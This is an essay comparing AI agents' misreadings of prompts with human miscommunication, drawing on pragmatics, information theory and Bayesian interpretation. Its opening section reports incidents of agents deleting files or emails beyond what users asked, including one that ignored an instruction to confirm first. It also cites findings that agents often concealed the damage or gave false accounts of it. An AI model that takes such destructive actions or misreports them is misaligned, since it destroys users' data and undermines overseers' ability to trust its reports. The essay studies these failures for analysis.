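# Whether AI systems' failures to grasp prompt intent differ in kind from miscommunication between people

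## What it is to miss what someone meant

People increasingly direct AI systems with prompts, which are instructions written in ordinary language. A person's intent is what they wanted the system to understand or do, whether or not the prompt expresses it. Prompts often fail to convey intent, as when someone asks for one bug fix and gets a rewritten program. Requests between people also go wrong, which raises the question of whether the two kinds of failure are the same. According to the continuity view, AI failures to grasp intent are ordinary miscommunication, different at most in degree. According to the difference view, they happen because AI systems lack something that human hearers have. A third position is that much of the dispute comes from confusing misunderstanding a request with not trying to fulfil it.

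### One request, two hearers

A manager who needs space on a shared drive looks at a project folder and writes to a colleague who joined the firm on Monday, "clean up the old files in this folder". She could equally send the message to an AI agent, a language model connected to software that lets it act. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe how such an agent works. The model receives the prompt and produces text, including commands. A program called the harness runs those commands on the user's machine and returns the results to the model, which then issues the next command. This loop may run hundreds of times before the task ends.

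Trouble can start before anyone reads the message. The manager knows that she wants space, but she may not have thought about the signed contracts from two years ago in the same folder. In that case, she has no intent about them yet, even though she would have firm views if asked, and whoever carries out the request will have to decide what to do with them.

The wording is also ambiguous. "Old" might mean untouched for a year, replaced by a newer version, or left over from a finished project. "Clean up" could mean deleting, archiving or sorting into subfolders. The request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open something that affects whether she gets the result she wanted. Wording it more carefully would help only up to a point. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a complete instruction would have to list every relevant constraint,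 rule and expectation, and that nobody could write such a list without giving up the convenience of asking in plain language.

So the hearer has to settle on a reading. The new colleague will probably leave the contracts alone, because he knows that firms keep contracts. Agents sometimes settle on readings that look bizarre to the user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes agents that deleted files their users wanted archived, and one that deleted all of a project's code when asked to remove only the files it had created. In *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026), testers gave a personal agent only the instruction "Protect the environment", and it deleted some of the workspace files. The audit attributes this to a mismatch over what "environment" meant and to the agent's stored memory of earlier file work. *Just Do It!?* (2025) contains a test closer to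 the manager's request. The user mentions a script that tidies the directory, but the directory holds two scripts, and agents often pick one by its name and run it without reading it, which deletes everything.

Jones and colleagues likewise list vague clean-up requests among the recurring triggers of over-broad deletion by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two models from late 2025. They used an automated search that kept rewording harmless requests until one led to harm. The search shows that such wordings exist, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary clean-up requests lead to harm.

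A hearer can also understand a request correctly and then carry it out wrongly. Jones and colleagues give the example of an agent that knows the user wants to keep a file but clicks Delete instead of Save. The AI Incident Database records a case from February 2026 in which Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, said he had asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. It deleted a folder with roughly 15 years of family photographs, which he later recovered. According to the agent's message, which Futurism quotes from a screenshot, its script ran a delete command on what it had taken for a separate, empty folder. If that account is right, the agent did not misunderstand what Davidov wanted but made an error in carrying it out, as people also do, though usually more slowly.

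The last step is noticing the mistake. Where a report showed how the agent reacted to the harm, Zhong and colleagues found that in 68 percent of cases it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. It acknowledged the damage and apologised in 21 percent, and gave a false account of what had happened in the remaining 11 percent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did admit its mistake in one case in September 2026. A developer had told it to work on copies and leave his original files alone, but some folders among the copies were pointers to the originals. The agent followed them and deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), which draws on a TechRadar report. It then immediately told him to stop and read, because it had broken something.

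Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files, which give a rough idea of where agents go wrong. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most concern Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini or Copilot. The researchers trace 76 to a wrong goal, 50 to a wrong scope and 27 to misuse of a tool. In 38 the model ignored an explicit instruction, and in 28 the instruction was missing from the model's input because the harness shortens that input during long sessions. A single report can count more than once. However, people post about disasters, and the study has no matching set of reports about new colleagues given access to a shared drive, so it cannot show that agents do worse than people or that they fail differently.

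In complaints about agents in general, however, a good share of the users who did not get what they meant had said what they meant. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to sort 6,623 complaints from Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. Breaches of an explicit instruction made up 13.0 percent of the complaints, and departures from the expected course of the work, such as an agreed plan, made up another 11.5 percent. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users in the summer of 2026, who rated the more severe kinds of failure as harder to notice.

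### What the words mean and what the speaker means

Philosophers of language have studied interpretation most closely, and they usually start from Paul Grice (1913–1988). Grice distinguished a sentence's literal meaning from what a speaker means by using it on a particular occasion. On his account, speaker meaning consists entirely of intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* sets out his analysis of a request. Someone who says "Close the door" and means it intends the hearer to think the speaker wants the door closed, and to form the intention to close it partly for that reason. If a draught made the hearer shut the door instead, the door would be closed without anyone having meant anything.

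On this account, to miss what someone meant is to fail to recognise an intention of that kind, and a hearer can do this even if they understand every word. The manager's colleague might know what "old" means and still not know which files she wants gone.

Hearers work out what a speaker means from the words, the context and assumptions about the speaker, a process called pragmatic inference. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) proposed that people in conversation normally expect each other to contribute what the shared purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. He called this the cooperative principle and grouped more specific expectations under it: that speakers will say as much as the purpose needs and no more, say what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. Hearers reason from these expectations. In his best-known example, a driver says he is low on gas,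 and a passer-by replies that there is a station around the corner. The reply does not state that the station is open, but it would be pointless if the station were closed, so the driver concludes that the passer-by thinks it is open. The passer-by could cancel this suggestion without contradiction by adding "but I don't know whether it is open".

The same reasoning applies to the manager's message. She would not have needed the word "old" if she wanted the folder empty, so some files must stay. And because she wrote while the drive was full, she probably wanted to free up space, not just tidy the list.

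Grice thought that the principle governed practical help as much as talk. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. Someone who needs sugar for a cake does not expect to be handed salt, or a good book while mixing the ingredients. An agent that empties the whole folder is like a helper who hands over six screws, and its user feels the error as a failure of cooperation even if every deleted file was, by some definition, old.

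### Common ground and repair

Pragmatic inference depends on shared premises, usually called common ground. The psychologist Herbert Clark uses the term for everything that the members of a group think they all know, believe, perceive or take for granted together (*Common Ground*, 2025). Some of it is communal, so two dentists who have just met can take dentistry for granted. The rest is personal and comes from things that particular people have been through together. The new colleague starts with communal common ground, such as the habits of office workers. By Friday he will also have sat through the meeting where the manager complained about duplicate drafts, and "old files" will mean something more definite to him.

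Two parties can hold the same information without its being common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates this with emails. If Betty writes separately to Fred and to Barney that she will be in town tomorrow, both men know it, but neither knows that the other does. If she writes one message to them both, they can make plans based on it. The same distinction applies to AI agents that can search a user's mail. If an agent has the minutes of a meeting in its input but the manager prompting it does not know that, she cannot rely on the minutes when she words her request.

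Clark thinks that chatbots have no personal history to share with anyone, and that English-speaking ones belong to no community except that of English speakers, so a nuclear physicist will wonder whether to talk to one as they would to a fellow physicist. His argument is at least as much about what people can assume about a chatbot as about what it can do, and a physicist who has tried a current model may assume more than Clark allows.

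Common ground also has to grow as a conversation goes on. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) uses the term "grounding" for the process by which speaker and hearer reach the mutual belief that the hearer has understood well enough "for current purposes". The paper distinguishes four states a hearer may think he is in: he did not notice that the speaker said anything, he noticed but did not hear properly, he heard the words, or he understood what the speaker meant. A hearer who knows he has only heard the words can ask what the speaker meant. If he wrongly believes he has understood, he sees no reason to ask, and the speaker has to spot the mistake in what the hearer does next. In an example the paper borrows from the Marx Brothers, Groucho wants Chico to meet Mr. Jones, and Chico asks where he should meet him, which at least shows Groucho that his introduction has failed.

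Fixing such a problem is called repair. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* describes a repair as running from a trouble source through an initiation to a completion. When the hearer starts the repair, *Eyebrow movements as signals of communicative problems in human face-to-face interaction* distinguishes an open request ("huh?"), a request about one part of what the speaker said ("who?") and an offered guess ("you mean John?"). The colleague might say "sorry, what?", "which files?" or "you mean the drafts from before the merger?". The last two are clarification questions, which a hearer asks to find out what the other party meant. Hearer-initiated repair appears to be very general. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) compared 12 languages from 8 families and found the same system in all of them.

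People talking face to face usually notice a misunderstanding within a turn or two. An AI agent may run two hundred commands before its next message to the user, and by then undoing the damage may require restoring from a backup.

### How a language model comes to follow instructions

The new colleague learned what people want from requests by growing up among people who made them. A language model begins to learn this in pretraining, when developers train it to predict what comes next in a vast body of text. The resulting model has learned a great deal about how people ask for things and what they tend to mean, but it has no settled tendency to do what they ask. Given the manager's sentence, it might continue with a second request or a forum reply about disk space, because text like hers often continues that way.

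Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions paired with suitable responses. Next, people or other models compare alternative responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred sort of response more likely. For agents, developers usually add practice on tasks whose outcome software can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. In most of this training, the judge of the response neither wrote the prompt for a purpose of their own nor has to live with the result. Training therefore favours the reading that looks right to a third party or passes a check, which is usually, but not always, what the writer of the prompt wants.

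### Five tests of a difference in kind

Saying that the agent's failure differs in kind from the colleague's can mean at least five things, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that these failures differ in kind can be a claim about causes. If both hearers delete the contracts because "old" was ambiguous and they guessed wrong, their failures have the same cause. If the manager had written "keep the contracts" but the harness later cut that line from the model's input, the nearest human counterpart is forgetting, though how near is debatable. An agent that was never trying to do what she wanted would fall outside the comparison, because it would lack intent alignment, which is separate from understanding her.

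A difference in kind can also mean a difference in the pattern of errors. Two hearers may each misunderstand one request in ten but never the same one. Testing for this requires giving people and models the same requests and checking whether they misunderstand the same ones in the same way. Collecting more incident reports would not help, because they don't make that comparison.

People who write prompts for a living will care more about remedies. Fuller wording, background, a timely question and a plain rule all help between colleagues, but they may not work on a model. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI safety and alignment work in Meta's superintelligence team, said that her OpenClaw agent had ignored the instruction "confirm before acting" and deleted more than 200 emails, as TMTPost (2026) reported. Most employees would have followed that rule. A single incident cannot show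 how often agents break such rules, but it is the sort of evidence needed to test whether these remedies work on models.

A fair comparison also has to put the person and the agent in the same situation. The colleague has had a week of meetings and can ask the manager questions, while the agent has often had one line of text. One can give a stranger the same line and no way to reply, or give the agent the week's history and a way to ask questions. If a difference disappears under these conditions, it came from the situation and is little evidence about the hearer.

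The remaining test is whether one hearer lacks something that understanding requires. Depending on the philosopher, this might be intentions of its own, a body, or a place in a community of speakers. Error rates do not settle the question, because on such a view a hearer might sort the folder perfectly every time without understanding anything.

A failure on a single test is weak evidence of a difference in kind, because human listeners also differ from one another. A colleague who began learning English last year will misread some requests for reasons that never affect a native speaker, and different remedies will help him, but nobody concludes from this that he does not really understand people.

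The tests can also disagree about a single incident. Suppose the colleague and the agent both delete the signed contracts for the same reason, that each took "old" to mean "unchanged for a year". The manager tells them both never to delete contracts. The colleague remembers, but the agent complies only until a long session pushes the rule out of its input, and then it deletes the next batch. The same remedy has worked on the person and failed on the model. This difference disappears when their situations are matched. A temporary worker who never heard the rule also deletes the contracts, and the agent stops deleting them once the harness supplies the rule at every step. A single folder is too little evidence to show a pattern of errors. Someone who holds that understanding requires membership in a community of speakers will say that the agent misunderstood nothing on either occasion, because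 it was never in a position to understand.

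## The view that every hearer must guess at intent

People who hold the continuity view argue that no hearer has direct access to what a speaker wants. The manager's colleague and her AI agent both have to infer her intent from her words. They can get it wrong because her wording fits more than one intent or because what they already believe leads them to the wrong one, and neither reason depends on whether the hearer is a person.

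### What remains uncertain after the words arrive

In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon published a mathematical theory of how signals carry messages. One of the quantities he defined, equivocation, measures how uncertain a receiver still is about the message once the signal has arrived. It is written H(X|Y), where X is the message sent and Y the signal received:

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(x|y)

Here p(x|y) is the probability that the sender sent x, given that y arrived, and the sum averages over every combination of message and signal. The result is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

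Suppose the manager can send only "keep" or "delete" and uses them equally often. Before a message arrives, her colleague has one bit of uncertainty about which she chose. The equivocation is the uncertainty that remains after it arrives. If the line is perfect, the equivocation is zero. If the line swaps the two messages 11 percent of the time, about half a bit remains. If it swaps them half the time, the whole bit remains, and he would do as well by guessing.

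Shannon also proved that a sender who stays below a channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information, can make errors as rare as she likes by choosing a suitable code. Digital networks do this well enough that a prompt almost always arrives letter for letter. The equivocation about her text is then close to zero, but she can still lose her contracts, because X in the formula is the string of symbols she typed and not what she meant by it. If M stands for her intent, even perfect transmission leaves the hearer with uncertainty H(M|X), which is what remains after reading exactly what she typed.

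Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, contrasts human conversation with Shannon's theory, which assumes that sender and receiver share fixed rules for encoding and decoding. People encode and decode using their own knowledge of the world, which the other person cannot inspect, so their understandings can diverge without either noticing. Keysar (1998), in *Language users as problem solvers*, gives the example of a recommendation letter which says that anyone who gets "this fellow to work for him would indeed be fortunate". The employer can read every word and still not know whether the writer means praise or a warning.

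### Interpretation as a calculation

Bayes' rule describes how a hearer should choose between readings:

P(intent | words) ∝ P(words | intent) × P(intent)

P(intent) is the prior, how likely the hearer thought each intent was before reading the message. P(words | intent) is the likelihood, the chance that a speaker with that intent would have chosen those words. Multiplying the two for each possible intent, then scaling the results to add up to one, gives the probability of each intent after reading.

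"Clean up the old files" could mean archiving them or deleting them. Suppose a manager who wanted them archived would use these words half the time, because she might well write "archive" instead, and one who wanted them deleted would use them nine times in ten. Two hearers agree on those figures, but one came from an accounts department, where people rarely throw anything away, and the other from a software team that deletes leftover files every week.

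| | Archive | Delete |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the words, for both hearers | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Accountant before reading | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Accountant after reading | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Programmer before reading | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Programmer after reading | 0.19 | 0.81 |

For the accountant, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for "archive" and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for "delete", so the probability of "archive" is 0.40 out of 0.58, or about 0.69. For the programmer, the products are 0.15 and 0.63, which gives about 0.19. The message raised the odds of "delete" by the same factor for both hearers, but their priors were so far apart that the accountant still favours "archive" while the programmer favours "delete". With these likelihoods, anyone whose prior for "archive" is above about 0.64 will still favour archiving after reading the message.

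If the manager wanted an archive, the programmer has misunderstood her without making any mistake in reasoning. He is also more certain of her intent than the accountant is, with 0.71 bits of uncertainty left, in Shannon's units, against the accountant's 0.89. A hearer's confidence is therefore a poor sign of whether he has understood. If she wanted the files deleted, the accountant is wrong instead. Supporters of the continuity view hold that misunderstanding generally works this way, and that an AI agent can take either hearer's place in the table. Its counterpart to a prior is whatever its training text and current input make likely.

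A sensible hearer also considers how bad a mistake would be. Abbaschian has the hearer choose the reading with the lowest expected loss, which need not be the most probable one. Suppose that wrongly deleting the files is 20 times as bad as wrongly archiving them. For the programmer, the expected loss from deleting is 0.19 × 20, or about 3.8, compared with 0.81 from archiving. He should archive the files even though he thinks she probably wants them gone. An agent that deletes them may have interpreted her request exactly as the programmer did but given too little weight to the harm of a wrong deletion.

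The likelihoods in this example are invented. In a real conversation they depend on what else the speaker could have said, so if a manager could have written "archive" and didn't, that counts against the archive reading. Researchers who build Bayesian models of conversation have usually had to list these alternatives by hand, which limits the models to small sets of examples. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) had language models write the alternatives instead. Language models also judged them, for instance on how far a remark seemed to break Grice's expectations about conversation, and the remaining steps followed fixed rules. The language models reliably produced suitable alternatives but were weaker as judges, and they did better on intuitive questions than on theoretical ones.

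This gives the continuity view modest support, since knowing what people might have said or meant is a large part of the background a hearer needs. However, the researchers set the rules for combining the pieces, so the result doesn't show that a language model interprets prompts this way on its own. Bayes' rule sets a standard for good interpretation, which a person or a model could meet by a quite different process.

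### People misjudge how clear they are

If misunderstanding is the normal risk of communication, people should misunderstand each other often, and often without knowing it. Many experiments suggest that they do.

The best-known demonstration is an unpublished 1990 study by the psychologist Elizabeth Newton. *Auditory hindsight bias* (Bernstein, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) describes its design. One participant, the tapper, picked one of 25 familiar songs and tapped out its rhythm while hearing the tune in their head. Another, the listener, heard only the taps and tried to name the song. Listeners rarely could, yet tappers expected them to succeed about half the time.

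Bernstein and colleagues found the same effect with speech. They filtered the high frequencies out of recorded words, which blurs the consonants, and played them to 78 students. Students who heard only the muffled version of a word identified it 19 percent of the time. When students heard the clear version first, they estimated that 54 percent of their peers would recognise the muffled one. The gap was wider for whole sentences, with an estimate of 57 percent and an actual rate of 5.5 percent, even though the researchers accepted any answer with three quarters of the words in the right order. In an experiment with only 17 participants, a warning about the bias did not remove it.

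Unlike those listeners, who had a poor signal, an AI system receives its prompt intact. *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), by Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly, reports a closer match, an experiment in which listeners heard every word. According to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, 40 pairs of people worked through 16 ambiguous sentences, such as "Angela killed the man with the gun". The speaker knew which meaning to convey and said the sentence aloud, and the listener chose a meaning. Speakers believed they had conveyed the meaning in 72 percent of cases, but listeners had understood it in only 61 percent.

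Speakers mostly erred by overestimating how well they were understood. *Illusion of Transparency*, an essay about this line of research on Read the Sequences, reports that speakers thought they had been understood in 46 percent of the cases where the listener had misunderstood, but thought they had been misunderstood in only 12 percent of the cases where the listener had understood. These figures imply that listeners had misunderstood in about a quarter of the cases where speakers felt understood. The Chicago Maroon put that share at 46 percent, which is inconsistent with the other numbers.

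The listeners in Keysar and Henly's study, mostly undergraduates, were no better at judging their own understanding. Their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right, so a speaker who looked for signs of understanding would have learned little. They too misread with confidence, an error that people often treat as characteristic of chatbots.

In a second experiment, 37 people who knew the intended meanings listened to recordings of the speakers. They expected listeners to understand 56 percent of the time, slightly less than listeners did. Keysar and Henly concluded that the act of speaking causes the overestimate, partly because speakers know which pauses and stresses they used and assume that these worked. But in the later study of muffled speech, the participants did not speak, and knowing the answer was enough to produce a large error. Speaking and knowing the answer probably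 both contribute, in proportions that depend on the task. The speakers also read out sentences that the experimenters had chosen for their ambiguity, so the 39 percent failure rate does not measure how often ordinary remarks fail. Keysar and Henly did, however, expect people to be even more overconfident about sentences of their own.

Prompts are usually typed, which removes pauses and stresses. In five experiments on tone in email, published as *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005), Justin Kruger and colleagues found that people tend to overestimate how well they communicate by email. They attributed this to the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective, since writers "hear" the tone they intend as they type. In one experiment, described in the British Psychological Society's magazine *The Psychologist*, participants emailed a joke and guessed how funny the recipient would find it. Those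 who had just watched a video of someone performing the joke were more likely to guess too high, since they still had the performance in mind, much as Newton's tappers had the tune.

Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) argue in *The closeness-communication bias* that familiarity can make this problem worse, and report more egocentrism between friends than between strangers. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026) reports a similar result for listeners. Native Italian speakers overestimated their grasp of a speaker's intent more when they listened to Spanish, a related language, than when they listened to Northern Jiangsu Chinese. Native Mandarin speakers overestimated theirs more when they listened to Northern Jiangsu Chinese than when they listened to Spanish. The closer language made listeners more confident, and that confidence accounted for the larger overestimate. A defender of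 the continuity view could suggest that a chatbot's fluent English has a similar effect on the people who write to it, but none of these experiments included a chatbot.

### How often conversation needs fixing

Conversation works as well as it does partly because people keep correcting it. Dingemanse and colleagues compared 12 languages and found one shared system of repair. In 48.5 hours of informal talk among families and friends, hearers signalled a problem with what someone had just said 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes. The hearer's query and the speaker's answer together were only about as long as the remark that had caused the trouble.

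The figure includes trouble with hearing as well as with meaning. People were more likely to ask an open question such as "huh?" when there was noise or someone else was talking at the same time. The figure also leaves out misunderstandings that nobody noticed, so it does not measure how often people misunderstand each other. It does show that everyday conversation relies on constant correction. Comparing a one-line prompt given to an agent with an ordinary conversation between colleagues therefore means comparing a first attempt with a corrected result.

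People may also do less to repair misunderstandings when they talk to machines. Abbaschian cites a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which participants talked with a conversational agent, either through text or through a person who spoke the agent's words aloud. Participants started fewer repairs over text, and fewer still when they knew that an agent had produced the words. If users check less, more misunderstandings will go uncorrected, whether or not models take part in repair as people do.

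### One list of failures for people and machines

Abbaschian made the fullest attempt to put human and machine misunderstanding into a single scheme, in August 2026. The scheme draws on nine fields, including linguistics, conversation analysis, social psychology and communication engineering, which often describe the same failure under different names. Merging the duplicates leaves eleven mechanisms. The table applies them to the manager's request.

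| Mechanism | What goes wrong | With the manager's files |
|---|---|---|
| Intent underspecification | The speaker has not settled what they want | She has never thought about the contracts |
| Common-ground overestimation | Someone treats knowledge as shared when it isn't | She assumes the hearer knows that the lawyers need them |
| Perspective-taking failure | Someone knows the other's viewpoint but doesn't use it | The hearer knows she can't see the hidden files, and counts them anyway |
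| Encoding ambiguity | The wording allows another reading and the hearer picks it | "Clean up" becomes "delete" |
| Channel and medium distortion | The medium loses, delays or alters information | Her list of files to keep never arrives |
| Referential misalignment | The same expression picks out different things | "This folder" means another folder to the hearer |
| Presupposition mismatch | The words take for granted something the hearer does not accept | The hearer thinks that none of the files are old |
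| Pragmatic inference failure | The hearer gets the implied meaning wrong | The hearer sorts the files and frees no space |
| Illocutionary force mismatch | The hearer mistakes one kind of act for another | "Could these go?" was a question, and the hearer obeys it |
| Attributional distortion | Someone blames character or motive for a difficulty in communicating | The hearer takes her short message for irritation and avoids asking |
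| Repair failure | Nobody checks, or the check fails | The hearer reports "done" and she doesn't look |

Each of the eleven mechanisms belongs to one of eight stages, from forming an intention to noticing and correcting an error. Eight of the mechanisms usually create a misunderstanding. Distortion by the medium and attributional distortion usually make an existing one worse, and repair failure determines whether anyone finds out. Abbaschian counts a difference between intended and reconstructed meaning as a misunderstanding only if it would lead the hearer to act, commit or conclude differently. Abbaschian also excludes disagreement, such as when a hearer understands a request but refuses it.

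The scheme makes it easier to see that human misunderstandings can be as disastrous as any file-system error by an AI agent. One of Abbaschian's cases is the Tenerife air disaster of 27 March 1977. A captain radioed that his aircraft was "now at takeoff", meaning that it had begun its run down the runway. The controller thought he meant that it was waiting at the takeoff position. The aircraft hit another on the runway, and 583 people died. The misunderstanding arose mainly from the ambiguous phrase. Thick fog and the radio link made it worse, and the exchange that followed did not reveal that the captain and controller understood the phrase differently.

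Some of the agent failures in the first section fit the list easily. When the harness shortens a long session and drops the user's instruction, the medium has lost information. When an agent picks the wrong one of two scripts, it has matched the user's words to the wrong object.

However, the scheme is limited as evidence for the continuity view. It is a conceptual synthesis that Abbaschian describes as not yet validated. Three of the nine worked cases come from documented events, the rest are constructed or stylised, and one person classified them all. Ten of the eleven mechanisms are rated "high" for support across fields, but the rating reflects how many bodies of research back a mechanism and with what kinds of evidence, not how often the mechanism occurs. One mechanism rose from "moderate" to "high" after a search in another field, with no change in the underlying research. Most importantly,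 the evidence comes from studies of people, and Abbaschian presents the consequences for AI agents as implications still to be tested.

Abbaschian also says that an agent that writes or alters people's messages has "no capacity to notice its own misreading and no social reason to hesitate". The first part is too strong, since Claude Code did notice that it had deleted a developer's original files. The second part points to a possible difference between hearers that the eleven mechanisms would not cover. A new employee who isn't sure about the contracts has a reason to hesitate, because they could lose their job.

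### What the view has to claim

The fact that all communication is lossy does not establish that people and models lose the same things, though some defenders of the continuity view argue no further. Suppose the manager is equally likely to ask a hearer to keep the contracts, the drafts, the photographs or the invoices. One hearer can never tell contracts from drafts, or photographs from invoices. Another can never tell contracts from photographs, or drafts from invoices. Both are left with exactly one bit of equivocation, so they are equally good by Shannon's measure, but the first often confuses contracts with drafts and the second never does.

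The Bayesian account has a similar weakness. Whatever a hearer does, some prior would have made it reasonable. If an agent deletes the files, one can say that its prior for archiving must have been below 0.64. Unless one can find out the prior independently, this only redescribes the deletion. The claim that people and models use the same machinery with different backgrounds has the same problem, because "background" can include any difference.

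The experiments on people support the view's claim about speakers much better than its claim about hearers. The person writing a prompt is subject to the same illusions as Newton's tappers and Kruger's emailers, so an underspecified prompt is partly the writer's doing, whether a person or a model reads it. But studies of people interpreting other people cannot show how a model interprets a prompt.

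So the continuity view needs the stronger claim that, given the same request, the same background and the same chance to ask questions, a model's readings will differ from a person's only as much, and only in the same ways, as one person's readings differ from another's. This claim could turn out to be false. If it is true, requests that divide people should divide models along similar lines, background that corrects a person's reading should correct a model's, and a model should agree with people where they all agree on what a request means. The last of these tests is the hardest to pass, because ambiguous wording could not explain a model's misreading.

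The comparison then depends largely on which people set the range. A model's reading might fall outside the range found among experienced office workers but well inside the range found among strangers who have never worked in an office. The personal agent that deleted workspace files when told to "protect the environment" looks like a clear counterexample because it is hard to imagine a colleague doing the same, although programmers routinely call the setup in which their software runs an environment. To show that this was ordinary miscommunication, a defender of the view would have to give people the same three words and the agent's memory of earlier file work, and find some who also started deleting files.

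## The view that language models lack something human hearers have

Even if someone ran that experiment and a few people did start deleting files when told to "protect the environment", many people who hold the difference view would not change their minds, because they think a language model can never understand a request. Some say it lacks contact with the things words are about. Others say it lacks intentions of its own, or a share in the way people live. These claims are not all equally relevant to failures to grasp a prompt's intent. A hearer fails in this way when it doesn't recognise someone else's intention, and it isn't obvious that a hearer needs intentions of its own to recognise another's.

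### The octopus argument

The best-known argument for the view comes from two computational linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, where NLU stands for natural language understanding. They begin by separating form from meaning. Form is whatever one can observe of language, such as sounds, marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which they write as a set of pairs:

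M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. The relation M contains the pair (e, i) if people can use e to evoke i. "Clean up the old files" appears in at least two pairs, one with the intent that the hearer archive the files and one with the intent that the hearer delete them. Understanding the manager means getting from her words to the right i. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its literal meaning s, which stays the same across contexts. A hearer recovers s, then uses pragmatic inference to get to i.

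Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. They argue that its training data contain expressions but not the speakers' intents or the expressions' conventional meanings. The data therefore don't show which intents go with which expressions, and adding more text doesn't change this. They conclude that such a system cannot learn meaning even in principle.

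"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates this view with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot see the islands, but he is very good at statistics, and in time he can predict how B will answer almost anything A types. He then cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

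Small talk goes well, since a chatty reply only has to fit the conversation. Next A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and could not build the catapult, but he remembers how B responded to similar messages about mangoes and nails, so he replies "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this. If she does, Bender and Koller say, she alone has given the reply its meaning, by assuming that someone meant something by an English sentence. Finally a bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O cannot connect her words with bears or sticks, so he has nothing useful to send.

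The story tests both knowing what words mean and knowing how to fight a bear, so Bender and Koller also offer two narrower cases. In one, a model trains on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but gets no examples of the programs running. It then has to predict what a given program will output. In the other, a model trains on English text and a separate set of photographs, then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that both tests are ridiculously unfair, but say the unfairness is the point because it shows what the training data leave out.

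They also cite research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months did not learn a new word from someone behind a screen, but did from someone attending to the same object as them. These findings show how children learn, but there may be other ways to learn.

Bender and Koller define understanding as recovering a speaker's intent, so their argument, if sound, bears directly on cases where a model fails to grasp what the writer of a prompt meant.

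### What text can teach

The usual reply is that much of meaning lies in how words relate to other words, a view Piantadosi and Hill defended in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). For instance, parties sign a contract, it creates obligations, a court may enforce it, and a firm keeps it for years after it ends. Someone who knew all this would know most of what the word means, even if they had never held a contract, and text records such relations extensively. "Coconut" is a harder case for this view, because a person who knew only what people write about coconuts might still not recognize one.

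Bender and Koller grant that models learn which words are similar, but regard this as a weak reflection of meaning. Durt, Froese and Fuchs (2023) think statistical patterns in text reflect part of meaning but not all of it, since written words are only one part of how people use language. *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding and Large Language Models* similarly distinguishes context, which includes the world people live in, from "co-text", the numerical relations between one piece of text and others.

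How much this lack matters depends on the request. An agent asked to clear old files from a manager's folder needs to know that firms keep contracts, which it can learn from text, but it doesn't need to know what paper feels like. It also needs to know which files the manager counts as old. It can't learn that from general text, but a new colleague wouldn't know it either.

Another reply is that language models can infer intent from text. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting the next word can infer what sort of writer probably produced the text so far, and with what communicative intentions. This should help it predict, because what people write next depends on what they want. Text also contains many examples of people correcting misunderstandings, as when someone is told that the files are gone and replies, "I only meant the duplicates!" Kwon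 (2026) provides some direct evidence in *They Infer What You Meant*, decoding a sender's intent from the internal states of six models, even in versions with only basic pretraining.

This evidence counts against the claim that form carries no usable signal about intent, a signal that a hearer of prompts depends on. It doesn't give the octopus, which has access only to the form of messages, any experience of the objects they describe, such as coconuts.

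### How the 2020 predictions have fared

Bender and Koller expected the lack of meaning to show in behaviour, and they tested GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, in the octopus's role. When they gave it A's plea about the bear and the sticks, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" With a more elaborate prompt, it suggested punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store. They asked it five times to complete "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any pure language model.

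The arithmetic prediction proved wrong almost immediately. In 2020, GPT-3, which OpenAI trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers. Today's chatbots can add far larger numbers, give sensible advice about bears, explain what Java programs will do and answer questions about photographs.

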